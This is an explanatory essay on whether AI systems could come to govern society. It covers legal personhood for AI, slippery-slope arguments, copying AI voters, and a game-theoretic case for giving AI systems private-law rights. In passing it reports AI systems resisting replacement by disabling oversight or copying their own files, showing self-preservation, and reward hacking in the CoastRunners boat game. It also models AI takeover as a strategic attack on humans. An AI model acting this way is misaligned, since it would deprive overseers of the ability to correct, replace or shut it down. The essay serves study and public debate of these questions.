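# Could AI systems come to run society, and what would a robot-led social order look like?

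## What does it mean for machines to run society, and where does the worry come from?

The fear that machines might come to govern people is older than the computer. Today it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and above all AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other systems. People fear machine rule, a condition in which AI systems make the decisions that direct a society, whether or not the law allows it. Most of these systems have no body, though newspapers often write about robots. A program that approves loans or schedules the cranes in a port would matter just as much as a walking robot.

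The right to make a decision is often separate from control over it. Rule in law is formal authority to decide. A referee in a Sunday football match has this authority, so a goal stands once the referee awards it, even if everyone on the touchline saw the ball go wide. Rule in fact is actual control of the decision. A driver in a strange city may ignore the navigation app but seldom does, so the app determines the route.

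Software can hold considerable power in practice without any legal standing. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019) gives the example of investment banks whose programs trade faster than any human could. Most trades go through without human intervention, and the law treats each one as the bank's own act. The program owns nothing and has no rights, but it determines what the bank buys. The bank chose the program and can switch it off, so the program's control over individual decisions falls well short of control over the bank.

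### The worry as a chain of claims

Spelled out, the argument that AI systems could end up in charge runs through five claims:

1. AI systems act with less and less human supervision.
2. The law gives them rights, or at least the legal capacity to do things such as own property and make contracts.
3. They gather property and influence.
4. Humans come to depend on them, or AI systems outvote them.
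5. Humans can no longer reverse this.

Any of these could fail while the others held. Supervision may last because customers and insurers want a human to be accountable for mistakes. Legislatures may refuse to grant the rights. A system that can own things may own very little, for instance if its profits go to the firm that runs it. People can depend on a system without taking orders from it, as they do with the electricity grid. An arrangement may also be difficult to undo but not impossible.

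A chain of claims like this is also less probable than it seems. Suppose each of the five claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. Someone can therefore find each step likely and still think the whole chain is probably false.

But the multiplication covers only one route, and there are others. A company can hand its purchasing to software, and a ministry its benefit decisions, while humans keep every right on paper. Influence, dependence and irreversibility could all follow without a single legal right for a machine. Researchers call one such route gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over institutions as AI systems replace people in them, without any seizure of power. So a sceptic who shows that no parliament will ever grant rights to AI systems has closed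 one road. (Being outvoted does need rights, namely political ones. Dependence needs none.)

The worry is serious because of the claim about irreversibility. If a society could try machine rule, dislike it and stop, machine rule would be an ordinary bad policy.

### Butler, Čapek, Dubarle and Wiener

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, set out most of this chain in 1863. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which the Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June over the signature "Cellarius", applied the theory of evolution to machines. Butler argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, far faster than animals or plants had ever changed. In his account, usefulness to humans drove this change as natural selection drove change in living things. He also wrote that people kept adding to machines' "self-regulating, self-acting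 power", which he predicted would one day be to machines what intellect had been to humans.

Butler expected humans to become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and he thought they might be quite comfortable. Machines would have reason to treat humans well because they would need humans to feed and repair them and, above all, to make new ones. Human convenience drives the process, as more people each day spend their working lives tending machinery. Legal rights play no part, and neither does machine ambition, since Butler imagined the machines' minds as perfectly calm and free of wants.

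Butler ended by demanding that people destroy every machine at once. If they answered that this was impossible, he added, that would prove their servitude had already begun. But dependence alone doesn't quite prove servitude, since a city can't do without its water pipes either, and they don't make its decisions. Machines would rule only if they also settled choices that people would otherwise make. AI agents can do this and steam engines hardly did, so Butler's argument is stronger now than when he wrote it.

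It is unclear whether Butler meant the letter seriously. He recalled in a later preface to *Erewhon* that it was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the novel, published in 1872, a chapter called *The Book of the Machines* presents a treatise on mechanical consciousness, whose imaginary author asks whether it would be safer to forbid machines any further progress. Boyle (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an excerpt from a book on AI and personhood, reads the discussion mainly as an allegory of the quarrel over evolution. Some readers think Butler was mocking Darwin's theory by showing that it would make conscious machines possible too, while others think he was mocking the people who wanted to suppress it. Boyle thinks Butler was either deliberately ambiguous or changed his position. Butler's intent matters to the history but has little bearing on whether the argument is sound.

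Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", which his brother Josef had coined. A factory makes artificial workers, and humans gradually stop working and then stop having children. Governments arm the robots, which eventually revolt and kill every human but one, on the grounds that human history taught them to slaughter and dominate. The play combines the dependence that Butler described with a violent seizure of power. It fits poorly with the view that legal rights are what would let machines take over, because Čapek's robots take over without having any.

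Computers entered the discussion in 1948, when the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle presented *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book on control and communication in animals and machines, in *Le Monde*. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) recounts that the article ran on 28 December under a headline about a coming "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Dubarle had in mind machines that could administer human societies more effectively than their own members do. Such a machine might replace "the insufficiency of the minds and devices of politics", in the English wording that *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* takes as an epigraph, and Dubarle left open whether that would be for better or worse. *Règne machinal*, a hostile commentary by Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints his article. Butler had imagined humans sliding into subjection through convenience. Dubarle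 added another motive, that people might hand over government because the machine is better at it, and Isaac Asimov soon turned this idea into fiction.

Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The nearer danger, he thought, was that a person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. His first point described the machines of around 1950 and is now dated, but his warning about people still applies because it doesn't depend on the machines being very capable. The possibility of people ruling through machines also makes rule by machines harder to recognise. Someone whose loan or benefit claim has just failed might see little difference between a society directed by AI systems and one directed by their owners. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether any human could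 still make lasting changes to the system's decisions.

### What the law could give a machine

None of these early writers said much about law, where the modern worry often starts. Lawyers would not describe "rights for AI" as a single thing that a legislature either grants or withholds, but people who have this worry tend to treat it that way.

A legal person is any entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor trace the term to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask. Roman lawyers borrowed the word for the parts people play in legal life, such as owner, debtor or plaintiff. A human being is a natural person, while a non-human legal person, such as a company, is a juristic person. Neither kind has a fixed set of rights. For example, the law protects children but generally does not let them make contracts for themselves,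 and companies can make contracts and sue but cannot marry.

On one view, which Novelli and colleagues call singularist, an entity needs only a single right or duty to count as a legal person. On the rival cluster view, it needs a large package of rights and duties. Kurki defends a version of the cluster view with an imagined Robot Welfare Act, which forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots that people believe can feel pain. If the robots matter for their own sake, the Act gives them a right. But their owners could still buy and sell them, and animals with similar protection are not legal persons. The cluster view seems more useful here because it directs attention to which rights a machine would have.

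The standard tool for that question comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) sets it out, the word "right" covers four different relations between people. The last column below shows what each might look like for an AI system.

| Kind of right | What it means | Everyday example | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
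| Claim | Someone else owes the holder a duty | An employee's right to her wages | Its operator must not damage it without cause |
| Liberty (or privilege) | The holder has no duty to refrain | Picking up a shell on the beach | It may publish what it writes |
| Power | The holder can change someone's rights or duties | A ship's captain ordering a sailor to scrub the deck | It can sign a lease that binds a landlord |
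| Immunity | Someone else lacks the power to change the holder's position | A witness whom no court can order to incriminate herself | No official can cancel its ownership |

Protection against harm is a claim that limits what other people may do to its holder. By itself, it doesn't let the holder change what anyone else must do, so a machine with only this protection could not buy a share or vote.

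Ownership is different because it combines all four. The owner of a computer has the liberty to use it and a claim that others leave it alone. She also has powers to lend, sell or abandon it, and an immunity against anyone else doing so in her place. A vote is also a power, though a shared one. Together, votes change who makes the law and, through those lawmakers, everyone's duties. The worry about machine rule therefore comes far more from powers than from protection. It arises with private-law rights (to own property, make contracts and sue for harm) and still more with political rights (to vote, stand for office and take part in making law).

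Even powers need not be permanent. An admiral can relieve a captain of her command, and a legislature that has let AI systems own property could ordinarily repeal the statute. In legal terms, the claim that humans can no longer reverse what they have done means that AI systems have an immunity against repeal, such as one in a constitution. Lawmakers could grant a power without granting that immunity.

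Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, divides the reasons for granting personhood into instrumental ones, where personhood is useful to others, and inherent ones, where the being has a worth that the law ought to recognise.

Companies are legal persons mostly because it is convenient to have one name that can sign contracts, sue and answer for debts. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most advanced robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman thinks this would make accountability worse. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell the victim of a crash to sue the car, which owns nothing. Commerce doesn't need the change either, since existing statutes already validate contracts that software concludes on someone's behalf. Letting the machine hold assets would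 answer the objection that it couldn't pay, and Kurki notes that liability for an AI would require this. But a measure meant to compensate victims would then give AI systems property, an unintended step towards machines running society.

The appeal to inherent worth draws on the history of slaves and married women, whom the law once refused to treat as full persons. It has had less success beyond our own species. A New York court rejected a petition on behalf of a chimpanzee, reasoning that rights come with duties. Critics replied that infants have no duties either. Chesterman finds no evidence of consciousness in any existing AI system, and he warns that people readily see feelings in anything with a voice or a face. He does not rule out that a future system might change the answer. For now, he argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none is required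 to and none should.

The two reasons, worth and usefulness, also tend to support different rights. An AI's worth is mainly a reason to protect it. On Kurki's analysis, an AI that mattered for its own sake could be a purely passive legal person, like an infant, with no power to act. Usefulness is a reason to give an AI powers and duties, because a machine that can neither own nor contract is of no use as a legal person. The division isn't perfect, since someone who thought an AI system the moral equal of an adult human would presumably want it to vote. The case from usefulness also doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. Kurki points out that it is enough for a contract that the other side can rely on the system to adjust its behaviour once it has signed. The rights that matter most for machine rule could therefore arrive before philosophers agree on whether machines feel anything.

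## Would legal rights for AI systems lead step by step to machine rule?

A slippery slope argument claims that a first, acceptable step makes a later, unacceptable one more likely. Applied to AI, the argument might begin with a legislature letting AI systems make contracts because businesses find that convenient. A party to a contract needs money to pay with, so the next statute lets AI systems own property. Owners need courts to protect what they own. Before long the AI systems, or the people who profit from them, seek a say in the laws that govern this property, and society moves toward machine rule without anyone having voted for it.

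Someone can approve of letting software make contracts and still oppose it for fear that it would eventually lead to machine rule. Praising the first step therefore doesn't answer the argument. But an argument that doesn't require the first step to be bad is easy to abuse, since almost any reform could be the start of something worse. Whether it holds for AI depends on how each step would lead to the next.

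### Solum's two objections

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) imagined an AI system claiming the individual rights in the United States Constitution and considered objections that a court might hear. One was that humans should refuse, even if the system had every quality that makes humans moral persons, because granting the rights would not be in humans' interest. Solum called this the "anthropocentric" argument and likened it to American slave owners saying that slaves could have no rights because granting them did not suit whites. He admitted that the comparison would not persuade anyone who believes that morality covers only dealings between humans.

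Another version adds the fear that AI systems might turn out smarter than people and effectively immortal, so that as legal persons "they might take over". Solum labelled this "paranoid anthropocentric", illustrated it with *Terminator 2* and rejected it in a few sentences. The danger seemed remote to him. If it were real, he wrote, the solution would be not to create such systems, so the danger had no bearing on their legal status.

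This reply wrongly treats a system's danger as fixed before the law deals with it. A program that nobody may lawfully switch off could be dangerous in a way that the same program would not be without that protection. The reply also assumes that whoever decides about rights can decide what gets built, but by the time a judge hears an AI system's claim, the system already exists. Some current opponents of AI rights want to restrict both rights and design. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes, would forbid AI personhood and also forbid designing systems "such that they deserve personhood".

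### The "rights monster"

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) give a long and careful defence of the worry that Solum called paranoid. They argue that personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood.

They call it unjustified because, on their account, the law protects human beings for their own sake as lasting subjects who can be happy or suffer. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but they think the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They argue that even a conscious system might have the wrong kind of consciousness, and that the swarm-like way advanced systems now work makes this problem worse. If a thousand copies of one model answer letters at once, it isn't obvious whether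 there is one candidate for personhood or a thousand.

The prediction of disaster concerns juristic personhood, the kind that companies have, which a system could receive without feeling anything. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that rights exist to free their holder from control and to give it powers to act, so rights for AI inherently mean a loss of human control. He also thinks AI systems would gain more legal status than companies have, because people see them as human far more readily and because an AI system, unlike a company, can argue its own case. He expects that some systems, if given almost any rights at all, would use them to work towards the full status of a natural person, whether or not they deserved it.

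Only some legal rights would reduce human control over AI systems. A right to sue over an unpaid invoice, for example, would not stop the operator from retraining the system or unplugging it. Companies have many rights and still answer to regulators, creditors and shareholders. The argument that rights would lead to machine rule therefore depends mostly on the prediction that limited rights will expand into much broader ones.

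Hoel and Aguirre expect the slide towards machine rule to begin with companies. A legislature could let an AI system run a business without declaring it a person. A draft bill in Delaware would do this by creating an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have an AI agent as its manager, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Companies have gained many of the rights of people over several hundred years, and in Hoel's view an AI system in charge of one "inherits all those rights too". It could own property, go to court and spend money on elections, for example through super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums.

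"Inherits" slightly overstates the legal position. The company would hold the rights and the AI system would decide how to use them, much as a chief executive chooses what the company pays to broadcast without acquiring its freedom of speech. A system that directs a company's political money has political influence, whoever holds the legal right. But who holds the right matters a great deal for reversibility, because an owner who can dismiss the system can take that influence back, while a right that belonged to the system itself would survive the dismissal.

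They therefore recommend that lawmakers stay off the slope altogether by refusing AI systems even modest rights. Natural persons should control every AI system. Every system should be registered, and humans should be able to read its decisions in court, so that nobody can use an AI system to avoid liability. Developers should build what Hoel and Aguirre call "qualiaphobic" networks, which have as little capacity as possible for conscious experience, so that refusing them personhood wrongs no one. AI systems could still work inside organisations that humans run.

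The proposal about consciousness will probably meet the most resistance. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz attacked a similar proposal in a different paper, from the Center for AI Safety, for the "neutralization" of whatever might ground an AI system's claim to rights. He argued that engineering those attributes away would damage the systems' abilities and their alignment (how far they pursue what their makers or users intend), and would set humans and machines against each other. He would rather people considered not building such systems.

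### The right not to be switched off

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, gives a reason to worry even about protection against harm, which looked like the least worrying kind of right in Hohfeld's scheme. In remarks reported in The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate*, he said that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He compared it to granting citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials.

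If Bengio is right, the path from legal rights to machine rule could be very short. A single right not to be switched off, granted out of kindness, would remove the control that people rely on if every other control fails, even if the system owned nothing.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law would permit an off-switch even for an AI system with rights. They assume the hardest case, in which the law recognises a future system as a natural person with something like a right to go on existing. Courts routinely weigh rights against each other, and humans have a right to protection from catastrophic harm. Procedural due process (fair procedures, such as notice and a hearing, before the state takes away someone's liberty) governs how officials may act on the result. Permanent deletion might well fail this test, but they conclude that a reversible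 suspension, which saves the system's state so it can be restarted, would pass in almost every situation that matters for safety. They don't argue for giving rights to present systems or for building systems that would merit them.

The reply rebuts the claim that rights would make shutdown illegal. Humans have a right to liberty, but the law still lets officials quarantine infectious people and hold dangerous suspects before trial. A suspended program would lose less than a prisoner does, since it doesn't age. Bengio's worry still applies in a weaker form, because a lawful shutdown could be slow. A legislature that granted such rights would need to let officials suspend a system first and hold the hearing afterwards. It would also need to decide whether one hearing covers every copy of a system or each copy gets its own, since separate hearings for a million copies could overwhelm the courts.

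Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos puede ser catastrófico* that models told to think they have feelings and rights could become even harder to control. This danger would come from training, though, and a developer could cause it even in a country that gives AI systems no rights.

### What makes a slope slippery

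The American law professor Eugene Volokh took slippery slope arguments seriously, despite their poor reputation, which comes from how easily anyone can string together imagined steps. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), he asked how one legal decision could raise the chance of another that many supporters of the first would oppose. He described several ways this could happen and treated each as a possibility to check for in the case at hand. Four of them are relevant to AI.

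One step can make the next easier. A city might put cameras on its street lamps only to deter muggers. Adding face recognition later costs far less than building a surveillance network from nothing, so voters who once balked at the price may now agree. Rights for AI systems require similar groundwork. Before a program can be a party to a contract, someone must decide what counts as one program, give it an identifier and work out how to serve it with a lawsuit. After that, adding the right to own a patent takes little more than a line in a statute. The register that Hoel and Aguirre recommend would provide part of this groundwork. The same list that helps a court find the human behind an AI system would help a later legislature grant AI systems bank accounts. But it would also help officials find a system they wanted to switch off, so it could make control easier as well as the expansion of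 rights.

Laws also change attitudes. People with no firm view on a question often take the existing law as a sign of what is right, so a modest law can make a bolder one seem reasonable. This applies particularly to AI, since most people have never had to think about the legal status of software. Solum foresaw a related change in attitudes. He imagined an AI system that sues for its freedom under the constitutional ban on slavery and testifies that it is conscious, while the owner's lawyer insists that it only behaves as if it were. Solum thought the case could go either way, but that jurors who dealt every day with AI systems that behaved like conscious beings would lean towards believing the system's testimony.

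Public opinion is currently against legal rights for AI. In a June 2026 poll of registered American voters, which the Future of Life Institute cites in its case against AI personhood, 77 per cent said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control. Only 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. At least four states already prohibit AI personhood. Volokh's mechanism works best on people who haven't made up their minds. The poll suggests that most voters have, but a poll about a hypothetical future is weak evidence of how people will feel after ten years of talking to AI systems.

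People who would fight a large reform may also ignore a series of small ones, since each differs only slightly from what they have already accepted. Private-law rights could grow this way, through technical amendments that interest only commercial lawyers. The right to vote probably could not, because an AI system either may cast a ballot or may not, and a bill to allow it would be front-page news.

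Finally, a step can shift political power. A law that reduces the number of gun owners also reduces the number of voters who will resist the next gun law. For AI this is the most important of the four, because it alone gives those who gain from one step more power to win the next. This could happen even if AI systems wanted nothing, since firms that profited from AI-run companies would have both a reason and the money to lobby for wider rights. If the systems could vote, they could also push for those rights themselves.

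### What companies gained, and what they never got

Companies are the best available test case, because American law has treated them as persons for more than two centuries. Pasquale (2024) argues in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that robot rights resemble corporate rights far more than human rights. He sees this as a warning, because he thinks corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters by giving capital outsized influence over politics.

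Much of the history of corporate rights looks like a slippery slope. In 1819 the Supreme Court protected a college's charter from interference by New Hampshire, ruling that the charter was a contract. In 1886 the published report of a railroad tax case, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, opened with a remark by the chief justice that the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection covered corporations. The Court's opinion didn't decide the point, but later judges cited the case as though it had. In 1978, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence certain referendums. *Citizens United* (2010) extended this protection to independent spending for or against candidates. In 2014 Hobby Lobby, a family-owned chain of craft shops, won a religious exemption from a federal rule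 on health insurance.

Nobody planned this sequence in 1819. Judges took most of the steps, building on earlier rulings, and voters had no direct say. A statute that gives AI systems only the right to make contracts could therefore lead to legal changes its drafters never considered.

But courts and lawmakers limited the expansion of corporate rights. In 1906 the Court denied corporations the privilege against self-incrimination. The next year Congress barred them from giving money directly to candidates for federal office, and that ban still stands. No company has ever had a vote in a state or federal election, though a few local governments have given businesses a role in theirs. The City of London lets businesses appoint voters, and some small towns in Delaware have let companies that own property vote on town matters. In Newark, Delaware, one property manager cast 31 votes in a referendum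 through limited liability companies, and the city then changed its rules.

Whether AI systems would gain the same rights as companies depends partly on why courts gave companies so many. One argument is based on the people in a company. *Citizens United* described corporations as associations of citizens, who don't lose their freedom of speech by acting together. This argument wouldn't apply to a business with nobody in it. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, Solum rejected the corporate analogy for much the same reason, because companies still seemed to him to depend on the rights and property of human beings. The Future of Life Institute (2016) thought that AI persons might warrant tighter limits than companies because they lack the reassurance of having people behind them. It also thought AI systems might instead win more rights than companies because they seem more human.

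The other argument is based on the audience's interest in hearing speech. In *Bellotti* the Court held that speech can inform the public whatever its source. That reasoning does apply to machines, and companies have already tried it. Character.AI, which makes chatbots, faced a wrongful-death suit from the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy. Schneier (2026) recounts in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that the company argued its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that in May 2025 the judge did not accept this. OpenAI has since made a free speech defence in a similar case. The Institute for Family Studies thinks such defences imply something very close to AI personhood, but strictly they don't, because the right to listen belongs to the user. If a court did accept the argument, though, the constitution would protect an AI system's words from regulators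 even though the system itself held no rights.

The history of corporate rights thus supports the slippery slope argument for property and speech rights but counts against it for voting rights. If AI systems follow the same path, their political influence is more likely to come from campaign spending than from voting.

### Granting rights one at a time

Corporate history also shows that the law can grant rights separately, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and three colleagues, builds a proposal on this. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can separate as needed. If nobody can enforce a contract an AI agent has made, the law can create a target for sanctions and grant nothing more, without first deciding whether the agent is conscious. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood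 for AI* similarly notes that United States law has never had a single definition of who or what counts as a person.

Someone can hold some legal rights for a long time without gaining others. A permanent resident of the United States may own a house, run a business and pay taxes for forty years without gaining the right to vote for president, and owning property is not generally seen as a first step towards that right.

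Women's history shows that economic rights can also be followed by political ones. Mississippi let married women own property in 1839, other states followed, and in 1920 the Constitution barred the states from denying women the vote. The Future of Life Institute reports that one group, the United Foundation for AI Rights, likens bans on AI personhood to the laws that kept women from voting. Women, unlike companies, had a moral claim to equality and could press it. The law had been wrong about women, and each reform made the remaining exclusions harder to defend. AI systems can already produce arguments for their own equality, so whether contract rights lead to voting rights may depend on whether enough people come to think the claim is sound.

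In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard instead distinguish fictional personhood, which companies have, from legal identity, which human beings have. A fictional person's rights are derogable, meaning the state may limit or suspend them. Legal identity includes some non-derogable rights, such as the rights to life and freedom from slavery. Only legal identity comes close to what the previous section called an immunity.

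This distinction weakens the slippery slope argument in one respect. On their account, identity would be a response to what a system is, so a program could not earn it by accumulating commercial rights, just as no company has become a human being by growing large. But they also doubt that mixtures of the two would last, and expect them to produce incoherence. If they are right, societies could still freely grant individual rights to systems that are plainly tools, but would have less freedom to do so than Leibo and colleagues suppose for systems that come to resemble people.

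Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, also separate rights from consciousness, and they present rights for AI agents as a counterweight to the power of the companies that control them. This is nearly the reverse of Pasquale's prediction. Who would benefit probably depends on who decides how an AI system uses its rights. If its developer can retrain it overnight, the developer in practice holds any right given to the system.

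### A million voters and one program

Voting differs from the other rights because a group's voting power grows with its numbers, and programs are easy to copy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that, given enough hardware, digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans would in centuries. They could soon outnumber people, and their combined claims to resources and influence would grow with their numbers.

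Suppose a country has one million human voters, all of whom turn out, and gives AI systems the vote on the same terms. At first there is only one such system, but it and its copies keep copying themselves, so the number of AI systems doubles each day. They all vote the same way.

| Doublings | Copies | Share of all votes | What the copies could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,384 | 1.6% | Reverse an election that humans had decided by 505,000 to 495,000 |
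| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51.2% | Outvote every human in the country |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 67.7% | Pass a measure that needs two-thirds of the votes |

The whole process takes three weeks. If running a copy long enough to register and vote costs five dollars, a majority costs about 5.2 million dollars. Human parents can also produce voters, but each child takes eighteen years to reach voting age and may well disagree with them. The last row is the most serious because, if two-thirds of voters can amend the constitution, the copies could write their own right to vote into it, and humans would then lack the votes to remove it.

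If the same system had the right to make contracts but not to vote, copying itself would not give it more money. If it started with a million dollars, each copy would have about 95 cents after twenty doublings. The copies also couldn't impose a contract on anyone, because the other party has to agree to it. A majority vote, by contrast, binds even the people who voted against it.

The example is deliberately crude. Copies that had led different lives might vote differently. A legislature could also give one vote to each family of copies, or forbid a system with a vote from copying itself. But if every copy is a person, one vote per family denies most of them an equal say, and if the copies are not persons, it is unclear why the family should vote at all. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could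 be disastrous for humanity. They recommend reforming moral norms and institutions, and planning in advance what kinds of digital minds to create.

A human might also control the copies. The property manager in Newark voted 31 times without an AI system, using companies that were cheap to set up. If software could vote, the owner of a data centre could do the same on a national scale. The result would look like machine rule but would be closer to a coup by the owner.

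The right to contract also carries risks, because copying an AI system multiplies its labour, though not its money. If the million copies could each earn ten dollars a day after expenses, they would make ten million dollars a day. Customers and competitors would limit these earnings, as they do for any business, and the price of the work would fall as the copies multiplied. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein can therefore propose basic private-law rights for AI systems as a way to protect people. But where the law lets companies spend freely on elections, some of the earnings could pay for political advertising, even if only humans could vote.

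## Could giving AI systems rights make conflict with humans less likely?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, reverse the slippery slope argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026. They argue that withholding all rights from advanced AI systems is the dangerous course, because a system that owns nothing, and that its owner may delete at any moment, risks little by fighting. Being able to trade would give it something to lose. Their argument doesn't depend on kindness or on machines being conscious.

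### What they assume

The argument concerns future systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work. Salib and Goldstein assume that these systems have goals that differ from what humans want. They use "goal" to mean only a state of the world that a system's behaviour tends to bring about. They also assume that the systems reason strategically, predicting what others will do and planning around it. Their last assumption is that the systems are moderately powerful, so humans cannot reliably control them but the systems cannot be confident of defeating humans.

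They expect goals to conflict because developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour and cannot simply write a goal into them. In a well-known case, a program learning to race a boat in the video game *CoastRunners* earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

The law treats an AI system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it at will, with the backing of courts and police. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner has reason to replace it. The system has reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it is gone. In tests that Salib and Goldstein cite, some models that learned of plans to replace them tried to disable their oversight, or copied what they took to be their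 own files to another server. The owner would also be too willing to risk retaliation, because it would keep the whole benefit of a better system but share the danger with everyone else.

### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and AIs as a two-player game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack means anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Each cell of the table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

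| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AIs do better by attacking, whatever humans do. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

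Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. This result depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes, and the ranking follows from simple assumptions about war. The winner takes resources the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, and striking first beats waiting to defend. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because a system that already expects to be deleted has nothing worse to fear.

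The result depends on each side gaining more from a surprise attack than from peace. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side instead of 3,000, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and only mutual fear could start a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation might be a game of this kind, or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but doesn't show that humans and AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

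### Why protection from harm falls short

Bengio worried that a right not to be switched off would protect AI systems too well, but Salib and Goldstein think that, on its own, it would do too little to prevent conflict. Suppose the law forbids humans from needlessly deleting AI systems or changing their goals, but still lets owners work them around the clock. Humans would then choose between exploiting the AIs and ignoring them, and the AIs would choose between attacking and obeying.

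| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans still do better by exploiting, whatever the AIs do. But an exploited AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. This apparent success lasts only while humans keep exploiting the AIs. If humans left them alone, an AI would get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

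The peace is also fragile, because the new right creates no wealth and only moves some from humans to AIs. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to ignoring them, so a deal requires more than 4,000. The original game had 5,000 to divide, which is enough. If that amount, the prize for a one-sided attack, were 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

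The AIs might not believe the promise of better treatment. Every improvement requires humans to give something up, so the AIs would have reason to expect humans to reverse it. Humans who expected AIs to grow stronger would also be tempted to attack while they still could.

### How trade changes the payoffs

A contract in which humans and AIs promise not to attack each other would be useless, because if the AIs broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein instead hope that ordinary contracts for goods and services would make conflict less likely. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

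Without a court, even a simple sale is a prisoner's dilemma. Honest trade is worth 3 to each side, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. Once a court can order a cheat to pay damages and costs, cheating is worth only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

Three units look trivial next to a prize of 5,000. But a player can attack only once, while trade can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, and the game looks like this:

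| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Contract rights need support from other private-law rights. Without property rights, anyone could take what an AI system had earned. Without tort rights, which let a victim sue for harm, someone could present a threat to an AI system as an offer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portuguese inquisitors, who extorted money from wealthy Jewish merchants by threatening them with inquisition. They add that AI systems would need fair procedure in lawsuits over these rights.

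Private-law rights would also give the law some leverage over AI systems themselves. A regulator could fine an AI that had money or bar it from certain kinds of business, matching the penalty to the offence. On this view, a system of duties for AIs can't work until they have these rights.

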